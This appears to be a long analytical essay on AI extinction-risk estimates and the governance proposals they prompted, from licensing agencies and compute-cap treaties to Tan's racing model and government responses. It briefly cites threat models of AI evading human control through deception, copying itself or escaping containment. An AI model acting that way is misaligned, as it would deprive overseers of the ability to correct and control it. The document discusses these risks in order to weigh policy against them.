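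Altman also raised the idea of an international agency. He said that the United States should act first but that only a global approach would be effective, and he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent. The IAEA, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Altman admitted that calling for an AI equivalent sounded naive, but he thought it could work because few firms make the necessary chips and the United States has power over those firms.

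The pause got much less support. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether the signatories of the March letter had been right. Altman repeated that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but he thought audits and safety standards, rather than a fixed period, should hold companies back. He expected that a developer would one day find something it did not understand and need to stop, but he had not seen that yet. Marcus, who had signed, said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally" and would rather limit releases that put models in the hands of very large numbers of people. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, warned that the rest of the world would not wait, and Senator Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing."

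None of these objections was that the risk was too small. Blumenthal and Booker doubted that a pause would hold, which in the decision rule is a doubt about r, the share of the risk a pause would remove. Members of both parties supported the licensing plan without anyone giving a probability of catastrophe. Senator Lindsey Graham compared the plan to the licences for nuclear power plants, and Senator Dick Durbin could not recall another time when large companies had come to plead for regulation. Montgomery was the only witness who doubted the need for a new agency, and she preferred rules for particular high-risk uses of AI.

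Extinction hardly came up. Blumenthal quoted a 2015 sentence in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, the senator's own biggest nightmare. Altman responded by discussing jobs. Marcus interrupted to point out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the committee what was. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

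### OpenAI's proposal

Six days later, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described the danger more directly in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They predicted that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence, would be more powerful still. They wrote that "given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive," but did not estimate how likely that risk was.

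The proposal centres on an international authority, "something like an IAEA", to oversee any AI project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems meet safety standards, limit how widely developers deploy them, and set security requirements. These powers go beyond those of the real IAEA, which verifies what countries do with nuclear material but does not license their reactors. Tracking compute and energy use would help the authority find the projects it had to inspect. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of its likely requirements, and individual countries could then make them law. The authority would deal only with existential risk, leaving each country to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

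OpenAI also suggested that the leading developers coordinate. Governments might set up a joint project for the developers, or the developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, with the new authority backing the agreement. The post gives no rate and no way of measuring capability, but such a limit could slow AI more than the pause that Altman had turned down. Suppose capability, on some agreed scale, would otherwise double every year, and the limit allows growth of only 50%. Progress that would have taken four years would then take almost seven, a delay nearly six times as long as a six-month pause.

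Systems below the threshold would not need licences or audits of this kind. The authors thought that the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that applying the same standards to them would distract from the real danger. An official with a low p(doom) could therefore accept the agency, because it would impose almost nothing on current products, and leave the argument about stricter measures for later.

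OpenAI gave two reasons for not simply stopping. It expected benefits ranging from better education to faster economic growth, and it thought stopping would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". It argued that the potential gains are enormous, the cost of building superintelligence falls every year, the number of people trying is growing quickly, and the technology lies on the path research is already following. It concluded that preventing superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

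This argument bears on the cost of a ban, C, and on r, so it could persuade someone with a very high p(doom). It is also a problem for OpenAI's own plan. If falling costs let more and more groups build superintelligence, an inspectorate would have to find them just as the enforcers of a ban would, or developers could avoid inspection by working in secret. Enforcing safety standards on every dangerous project may require almost as much surveillance as forbidding such projects. Developers would have less reason to hide from an agency that let them continue under supervision than from a ban. But tracking chips and electricity, which OpenAI offers as a reason to think inspection is feasible, would make a ban more feasible as well.

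### A sentence without a policy

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that funds and conducts research on large-scale risks from AI, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. In one 22-word sentence, the signatories agree that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence includes no policy proposal, probability or date.

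The statement was deliberately short. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said the centre had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message. A short text could unite experts who disagreed about which dangers were most serious and what to do about them, whereas some signatories of the longer March letter had rejected much of what it said.

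The centre said it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took them seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Without that, researchers who privately fear extinction may each keep quiet because the others seem unconcerned. Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private, and he wanted to correct the belief that there were only "a handful of doomers". The AI Impacts survey had already shown that such worries were common, but its answers were anonymous, and the statement attached names to them.

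The centre first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and the text then spread to employees of the main AI companies. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of publication. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the three chief executives, along with a former president of Estonia, professors at Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders did not sign, and neither did Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

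A person could sign the statement without holding a high-end estimate of the risk. Few people expect a pandemic or a nuclear war to kill literally everyone, so AI could rank alongside them without a large chance of causing extinction. Even a 1% chance of losing the world's eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, which most people would call a priority. The statement covers only two terms of the decision rule, p and L, the size of the loss. It leaves out r and C, so nobody can use it to work out whether a pause, a licensing agency or a larger research budget is worthwhile.

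The statement therefore made extinction a respectable subject for politicians to raise, because Nobel-level scientists and chief executives had signed it, but it proposed no policy they could vote for. OpenAI's post from the previous week was the most prominent proposal available to fill that gap.

### How far apart the signatories stood

Two of the best-known signatories gave different estimates of the risk. Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC in July 2023 that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. He combined a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade with a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn its power against humanity at scale. At a question session in June 2024, Hinton gave 10–20% after allowing for other experts' views, but more than 50% on his own judgement alone.

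Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the estimate of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. In September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Altman has refused to give even a range. In July 2026 he called the odds that AI wipes out humanity "very low" and said that anyone with an exact number must be better at statistics or prediction than he was, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

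| Signatory | Estimate and date | Outcome | Policy position in spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%, or over 50% on his own judgement alone (June 2024) | Human extinction or a comparable disaster | Slow development until researchers understand the risks |
| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% (July 2023) | A catastrophic outcome | Signed the letter calling for a pause |
| Dario Amodei | 25% (September 2025); range of 10–25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Did not sign the pause letter; kept developing advanced models |
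| Sam Altman | No number; "very low" (July 2026) | AI wipes out humanity | Licences, audits and an international agency, but no pause of fixed length |

The four gave these estimates after the statement, in some cases years after, so the table does not show what they believed on 30 May 2023. Such estimates can change a lot. Hendrycks put his above 80% in December 2023, up from about 20% two years earlier. The estimates also measure different things, since a future can go very badly without everyone dying. Hinton has told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

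Even so, the policies people supported do not match their risk estimates. Bengio's estimate falls inside Amodei's range, yet Bengio asked companies to stop training larger models while Amodei ran a company that trained them. A gap in p cannot explain this difference, but a belief about r could, because someone who expects less careful developers to continue during a pause will expect little safety benefit from joining it. Altman, who sounds the least worried of the four, proposed the most detailed plan for international control.

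The size of an estimate might still matter, as Hinton's two figures show. In the invented example from the first section, a pause is the best option for risk estimates between about 5.5% and 29%, and a treaty is best above that. Hinton's adjusted estimate would favour the pause and his unadjusted one the treaty, so his choice of policy could depend on how much weight he gives to less worried colleagues.

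### The idea reaches London and the United Nations

Governments responded more warmly to the idea of an agency than they had to a pause. By early June, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, wanted to launch a global AI watchdog and host an international summit, and planned to discuss both with President Biden at the White House. *Rishi Sunak wants to launch a global AI watchdog*, a forum post summarising a press report, traces the idea of an IAEA-style body to Altman, who had met Sunak the week before. This is fairly good evidence that Sunak had heard the proposal from Altman, its main promoter, but not that Altman had persuaded him. Sunak's support for a watchdog also left open whether it would carry out inspections.

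António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened a 12 June press briefing on false information and hatred on digital platforms with the alarm over generative AI, which he said was loudest among the developers who had designed it. According to the UN transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he said scientists and experts had called AI a threat to humanity's existence as serious as nuclear war, and "we must take those warnings seriously". The signatories had made a slightly weaker claim, that the two risks deserved attention together. The centre's own press release had also gone further than the statement, with a headline that put the extinction risk on the scale of nuclear war.

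Guterres immediately added that generative AI must not distract from the damage digital technology was already doing. Most of his prepared remarks concerned that damage, and his main proposal was a voluntary code of conduct for governments and platforms.

Guterres mentioned the agency only in answer to a question. Edith Lederer of the Associated Press cited the statement and its 350 signatories, and asked whether the UN should bring world leaders together to discuss AI. Guterres said he would appoint a scientific advisory board within days and create a high-level advisory body on AI after a UN summit in September. He added that he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. Asked to expand, he praised the IAEA as a solid, knowledge-based institution with some regulatory functions, "even if limited". But he said only member states, not the UN Secretariat, could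 create such an agency.

The UN secretary-general's support was real but committed him to little. He could endorse an agency without finding its budget, defining its powers or persuading the United States and China to admit its inspectors. He also gave no estimate of the risk. Still, the change since March was large. Reporters had laughed at a question about extinction in the White House briefing room, and ten weeks later he was citing the danger unprompted and speaking well of an international regulator.

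The transcript also suggests how these ideas reached Guterres. He took the warning from the experts' statement, which did not propose an agency. About the agency, he said only that people had discussed it "on different platforms", but he also mentioned that OpenAI's chief executive had recently attended a meeting of his senior management.

### The suspicion of marketing and self-interest

Altman's involvement made many people suspicious. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, had argued in March that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" about the power of AI was good marketing. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated the argument when the statement came out. It also reported that another technology writer, Alex Kantrowitz, suspected the campaign might be connected to executives' calls for regulation.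 It noted that social media companies such as Facebook had asked for regulation in the past and so got a say when legislators wrote the rules.

Other critics attacked the statement for proposing no policy. The journalist Natasha Lomas, quoted in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), observed that it did not call for a pause, which would "risk freezing OpenAI's lead". An essay in Undark predicted that action against extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers, and donations to sympathetic computer science labs. The first official responses were fairly close to this forecast. By the middle of June, governments and the UN had offered a summit and two advisory boards, and had spoken encouragingly about an agency.

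Senators and witnesses had already discussed the danger of regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the bodies or rules meant to restrain them. Marcus warned that heavy requirements might "keep out the little players" and change nothing else. Hawley said agencies usually end up serving the industries they oversee, and proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead.

Altman replied that regulators should put pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and leave small companies alone. This answers only part of the objection. A start-up building small models would not need a licence, but one trying to catch up with OpenAI would need one just as it became a serious competitor. Any rule that applies only to the most powerful systems has this effect, even if it is proposed by people with no commercial interest in AI, so the effect cannot show what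 Altman's motives were.

The theory that the warnings were marketing does not fit the academics well. Hinton gave up his job at Google, and Bengio and most of the other professors who signed had no product that a frightening statement would help to sell. The theory also does not easily explain why Altman called superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity in 2015, some months before he co-founded OpenAI. Marcus, one of the industry's most persistent critics, had little reason to flatter Altman, but he told the senators his impression that Altman's sincerity was obvious to someone sitting next to him.

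Altman's later conduct doesn't fully support either side. In May 2025 he told the Senate that the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his request for a licensing agency two years earlier. A company that wanted licences to shut out competitors would likely have kept asking for them. The change fits better with the suspicion that he never strongly supported strict rules, or that he adapted to a Washington less receptive to them. By September 2026 his position had changed again. He told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that he would defy his investors if he had to pause or stop development, and he hinted at a pact with competitors to slow down.

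The same suspicion returned that month, when Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on aligning AI with human intentions, posted that the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10%. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and Axios reported that many people saw the post as either a disastrous blunder or calculated "fear marketing". But safety concerns can also delay a share sale. Altman called OpenAI's own sale "ill-timed" because of them and said it would not happen before 2027.

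Motives matter most when an executive is the only source for a claim. An official who discounted everything Altman and Amodei said in 2023 would still have had to explain why Hinton and Bengio were worried. The same official would have had good reason to look harder at the details of the agency OpenAI proposed, because the company had a direct financial interest in where the threshold was set.

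## Treaty drafts and the risk estimates they depend on

OpenAI described its proposed international inspection agency in a few paragraphs of a blog post. From July 2023, researchers and campaigners wrote more detailed designs, and some drafted treaty articles. The designs range in strictness from a scientific panel that would forbid nothing to a worldwide halt on large training runs, possibly for decades. Under the decision rule, whether each design is worth its cost, C, depends on p and on r, the share of the risk it would remove.

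### Panels, standards and certificates

Eleven researchers, some at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, surveyed the milder options in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which described four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess evidence about AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. A safety project would give researchers computing power and access to advanced models, and a third body would spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries. The fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check that they had.

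The checks could be as light as countries reporting on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. Outsiders might instead review national regulators, as they do in civil aviation. Under the most intrusive checks, inspectors would look for large data centres and visit them. Ho and colleagues warn that countries will find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring.

They think a commission would be worthwhile in most circumstances, and they see experts' disagreement about extinction as a reason to set one up. A commission would remove very little risk directly. It would mainly produce a better estimate of p, which is more useful to a government seriously considering a pause or a treaty than to one considering only voluntary principles. Ho and colleagues doubt that a commission could reach agreement quickly, because there is little research for it to assess, whereas a recent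 climate assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers.

They are more cautious about the governance organisation, which they say may be valuable if advanced AI poses global risks and countries can't protect themselves by technical means alone. Robert Trager, one of the eleven, developed this idea with another group in *International governance of civilian AI*, published in August 2023. It proposes an international body that would certify whether countries have adequate rules, rather than certifying companies or individual models.

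To give countries a reason to seek certification, Ho and colleagues suggest that others could refuse to import AI from uncertified places, just as they refuse flights from places that fail international aviation standards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes the harsher penalty of barring uncertified countries from importing advanced chips. A country could end either penalty by improving its rules. Certification therefore places little burden on a well-regulated country, but it lowers the risk only if the regulators know which rules would make AI safe.

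### A single laboratory for advanced AI

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that one international laboratory should do all the world's advanced AI research. Everyone else would have to keep their training runs below a limit, with 10^24 operations as the suggested figure. The member countries would share the benefits.

Cloud providers would do most of the checking. Governments would require them to block any run above the limit and would verify that other governments were doing the same. Members would also track advanced chips and stop exporting them to countries that did not join or broke the rules. The proposal cites an estimate by Lennart Heim, who studies computing power, that probably about 30 organisations worldwide could assemble enough chips for a leading model.

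Only the consortium could build more capable systems. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to stronger systems; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

Hausenloy and colleagues expect a monopoly to reduce the risk in two ways. Its researchers would have no competitors to beat, so they could use safer but slower methods. They could also give up the current approach to training, which produces models that nobody fully understands. But Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many independent ones. Its discoveries could also be dangerous if they leaked, because a method that gets the same ability from a smaller model could make the largest models much stronger. And a monopoly does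 nothing about the chance that the consortium itself makes a fatal mistake. The paper leaves aside whether governments would agree to the plan.

### A treaty to cap training compute

Andrea Miotti, who helped write the consortium proposal, also drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), which would set two limits on training compute. Countries would ban systems trained with more than 10^24 operations. Developers of systems trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 operations would have to show that they were following safety rules, such as outside audits and numerical risk assessments. The treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they needed.

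The ban covers possession and use as well as training, and the draft makes no exception for existing systems. Read literally, it would have outlawed GPT-4, which millions of people were already using.

At first, governments would mostly check themselves. Each would report where its large collections of advanced chips were and promise to negotiate over inspections and a permanent agency. Each would also have to test an emergency plan for stopping a dangerous training run. Representatives would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti expects them to lower as better algorithms get more capability from each operation. The agency could lift the ban if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

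Miotti argues for the treaty by citing Dario Amodei's estimate that the chance of a civilisational catastrophe is "somewhere between 10-25%", though Amodei continued to train larger models.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) combined the cap with the consortium in a longer set of recommendations to Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Companies working below the cap but above a lower limit would have to provide positive evidence that their systems were safe. The March letter had similarly put the burden of proof on developers, but it had no fixed cap.

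### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published draft articles with a commentary on each. They kept Miotti's ceiling of 10^24 operations but added controls that Miotti's treaty lacks:

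- Developers could use no more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
- For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and give written approval, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.
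- Governments would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

People could continue to use existing models. A council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the agreement, and either country could veto any decision. Each country would also run its own checks. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips, and officials would interview the researchers capable of doing the banned work, probably thousands or tens of thousands of people. If a country refused to stop, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then try other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its project.

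Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for ending the halt open to debate. The conditions they suggest are that safety researchers have a record of solving such problems over many years, that there is agreement their methods would work on superintelligence, and that there is strong protection against misuse. Meeting these conditions could take decades. They say a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

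"A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable," Scher and colleagues write, noting that societies take strict precautions against much smaller dangers, as in the nuclear industry. They cite Amodei's range, Yoshua Bengio's 20%, and a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. MIRI's own leaders, such as Nate Soares, are far more pessimistic, but Scher and colleagues think 10% should be enough to persuade other people.

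They acknowledge that a halt would deprive the world of useful AI and end the United States' lead, that inspections could expose secrets, and that governments could abuse their new powers. But they argue that an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of tyranny, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence could dominate everyone else. They also think a halt would reduce other dangers, including mass unemployment and AI-designed weapons, so people who don't fear that AI will escape human control could still support it.

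### How high the estimate has to be

The drafts cite numbers for p, but for r and C they offer mainly arguments, which leaves the decision threshold open. As an invented example, suppose governments halt advanced AI for ten years to avoid a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive. About 60 million people die each year, or 600 million over the ten years. If the delayed AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, for example through faster medical research, the halt results in 60 million more deaths. If the halt also removes half the risk, the threshold is 60 million divided by half of eight billion, or 1.5%. The table shows the threshold under other assumptions.

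| Deaths the delayed AI would have prevented | Halt removes half the risk | Halt removes a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of deaths over the ten years | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| 50% of deaths over the ten years | 7.5% | 37.5% |

Someone who puts the risk at 1% should reject the halt in all four cases, and someone who puts it at 50% should accept it in all four. At 10%, the halt is worthwhile in every case except the one where the delayed AI would have been extremely useful and the halt works badly. Whether a 10% risk is enough to justify a halt therefore depends on how well the halt would work. Counting future generations would lower the risk needed to justify a halt in each case, while counting the possibility of a war over enforcement would raise it.

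A scientific panel is probably worthwhile even if the risk is only 1%, because it costs so little, and so is certification if it stays close to what careful countries already do. The two treaty drafts are worthwhile only if the risk is near the high-end estimates, unless the person judging them puts an extreme value on future generations or expects little benefit from advanced AI. The drafts also have different drawbacks. Miotti's would take existing products away from people, whereas MIRI's would leave those products alone but restrict research and bring inspectors into far smaller computing facilities.

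The risk estimate needed to justify the consortium is harder to determine. If the consortium succeeded, people would still get advanced AI, only later, so they might give up less than under a complete halt. Someone moderately worried about AI might therefore prefer it to either treaty, but would also have to believe that one laboratory, jointly controlled by rival governments, could make advanced AI safe.

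### Whether a compute cap would catch the right systems

A cap at 10^24 operations would have been strict even in 2023. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the limit. Miotti described the cap in *Taking control* as "around the size of ChatGPT", which fits the earlier model behind ChatGPT better than GPT-4. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. They knew their own ceiling was slightly below the leading open models, and they compared it with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required countries to scrap dozens of large warships.

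Compute is easier to monitor than data or talent, as the Future of Life Institute had argued, and regulators can estimate it before training begins. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a system's capabilities, but they note that nobody can reliably predict them.

The weakness of compute as a measure became clearer on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That is at most about five times the estimate for GPT-4, a far less capable model finished four years earlier. A rule that applied only above 10^26, the main reporting limit in the US executive order of October 2023, would not have covered most of the 2026 Claude models.

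The figure does not show that leading models would fit under the treaty drafts' ceiling, because 10^26 operations is 100 times higher. Anthropic used "considerably less" in many cases, as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), but a model would have to use less than a hundredth of 10^26 to be legal. The disclosure gives more reason to doubt that a fixed ceiling would keep working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would take less than 10^24 by early 2031, so a cap that governments never lowered would delay the abilities of 2026 by a little over four years.

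Lowering the cap to keep up with algorithmic progress would require governments to monitor ever smaller computers, and eventually ordinary people's machines. A group of 16 H100 chips, the largest that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, would need about 200 years at full speed to train a model with 10^26 operations. After ten more years of such progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 30 hours. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring personal computers morally unacceptable and perhaps impossible, which is their main reason for restricting research. They add that progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design that modern language models use, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, or two years' worth of ordinary progress.

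The research ban may be the most doubtful part of the draft. Inspectors can count chips, but a new training method can exist in a few people's heads. If researchers kept developing such methods despite the ban, the compute cap could protect people less and less, even if inspectors enforced it perfectly.

Readers of the forum LessWrong debated the disclosure within a day. One commenter, backslashN, called it "really bad news" for most agreements that depend on verifying compute, since computers outside the monitored facilities might soon be powerful enough to be dangerous. Another, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covered most Claude models rather than all of them, so the strongest might have used more compute. Nesov estimated that matching a top Claude model would take about 10^26 operations, even with the improved methods of 2026. If that is right, anyone building one in secret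 would still need a large data centre, so monitoring could work for now.

Some researchers have looked for a better measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until its methods for understanding and monitoring its models met a certain standard. Kaplan welcomed the idea but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss would reflect better algorithms, which a count of operations misses. But it is measured before reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to do things like write code and solve science problems, so a company could make a model much more capable without changing its loss.

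### Whether rivals would race even if they feared the result

MIRI's draft also depends on leaders acting once they understand the danger. Scher and colleagues expect that they would, but acknowledge that the United States and China were not worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this expectation, because two rivals in its model can agree that AI might ruin them both and still rush to deploy it.

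Each player can deploy advanced AI first or let the other do so. The AI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, it is worth V, and the second player receives a share S of that value. If it isn't, both players lose D. Deploying costs I. The expected payoffs are

first player: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second player: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad the catastrophe would be.

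Suppose the AI is 90% likely to be safe, V is 10, D is 100, I is 1, and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. The expected payoff is then −2 for going first and −10 for going second. Each player would rather deploy, even though the expected payoff is negative. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". If D doubles to 200, the payoffs fall to −12 and −20, but going first is still better by 8. The region also widens, because V would now have to exceed 23, instead of about 12, for deploying to have a positive expected payoff.

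Fear of a catastrophe can even speed up the race. Suppose one player thinks its own AI is 90% likely to be safe but its rival's only 80%. In the first example, going second then has an expected payoff of −20, and the advantage of going first rises from 8 to 18. This advantage does grow with D. A high p(doom) therefore gives developers a reason to hurry if they believe they are more careful than their rivals.

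The cancellation happens because Tan compares deploying with letting the rival deploy. In the third case, neither deploys and both get zero. A player who is sure the other will hold back should hold back too, since zero is better than −2. Within the suicide region, mutual restraint is stable once each side trusts the other, as in Katja Grace's simple game when the risk is 50%.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas the race is now under way and each player should expect the other to accelerate. The two models differ on what a rival will do, and inspections could give the players evidence about that.

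Tan's other assumptions are also strong. The model has two identical players who agree about the danger, and the loser of the race gets almost nothing. Tan argues that extra players would not change the main result, and leaves unequal losses for later work. If advanced AI gave the winner only a temporary lead, losing the race would be much less frightening.

Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave these payoffs unchanged, and suggests three remedies. Developers could deposit money that they would lose if they deployed a system without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of a global catastrophe to offset the whole danger. Tan admits nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still help. Governments could also promise the loser part of the prize. In the first example above, the loser would need about 48% of the prize for both players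 to wait as long as is best for them jointly. The consortium proposal already includes a similar arrangement, since its members would share the benefits equally.

The third remedy is verification. It reduces the pressure to race while both players are far from success, because each can see that the other isn't about to deploy. Near the end it can increase that pressure, since a player who sees a rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system. MIRI's low ceiling partly addresses this because it would stop everyone well before that point. But its draft lets countries keep their chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could then break out of the agreement quickly. If members also dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version so that people could keep using existing AI.

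### The United Nations advisory body's answer

António Guterres promised a UN advisory body on AI in June 2023, and in September 2024 the body gave its conclusion on whether to create a strong agency. Its members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

The United Nations body concluded in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far". It added that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It recommended an international scientific panel, regular policy discussions and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. These are close to the mildest options that Ho and colleagues had described.

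The body left open the possibility of a strong agency. In its closing reflections, it says that such an institution might become necessary if the risks grow "more serious, and more concentrated". Developments that it says could justify one include the prospect of AI that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence, which it did not see in the AI of 2024. It suggests that the agency could, for example, set safety standards, investigate incidents and verify that countries meet their obligations.

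The body also doubted the nuclear comparison. The IAEA deals with weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the body expected AI weapons to be neither. This is a doubt about r, and a higher p would not remove it. Large training runs fit the comparison better because they need many chips and a lot of electricity.

The conditions for creating an agency are harder to apply than they look because the first requires officials to estimate a probability. That condition is only the prospect of uncontrollable AI, since the body warns that a response may come too late if governments wait for a threat to emerge. In 2024, an official who agreed with Soares could have argued that the condition was already met, while one who put the risk at 1% could have argued that it was far from met.

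## Risk estimates reach governments and legislatures, late 2023 and 2024

The governments that responded to the warnings of 2023 chose some of the milder policies then under discussion, most of them ways to gather information. Britain founded an institute to test AI models, the United States required companies to report their largest training runs, and 28 countries agreed to study the danger together, but none adopted a pause. California's legislature went further and passed a bill that could have kept a dangerous model off the market, but the governor vetoed it.

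### Eight days in the autumn of 2023

Six days before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the British prime minister quoted the Center for AI Safety's full sentence about extinction and said that leaders had a responsibility to take such warnings seriously and act (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). But he also described losing control of AI completely as one of the "most unlikely but extreme cases", told people not to lose sleep over it, and noted that some experts think it will never happen. He argued for acting because, however unlikely the disaster, its consequences would be "incredibly serious".

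Sunak concluded that Britain should not "rush to regulate", arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He did not say which findings would persuade him to regulate. His government had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and he now announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models for dangers ranging from bias to the most extreme risks. He had wanted a global watchdog in June, but by October he was proposing an expert panel, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the state of the science.

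President Biden signed an executive order on AI four days later. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists loss of control among the risks to national security and public safety. Its definition of a dangerous model includes models that could help non-experts make biological weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or permit the "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

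The order used the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to require reports from companies developing such models. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of safety tests, including whether a model could copy itself. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

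The main threshold was well above GPT-4's estimated compute, so the rule probably applied to no existing model. A company above the threshold had to report its work but did not need permission to continue. Someone who put the risk at 1% could easily accept this requirement. Officials would also have learned from the reports who was training large models and where, which they would need to know to enforce a pause. A new president rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

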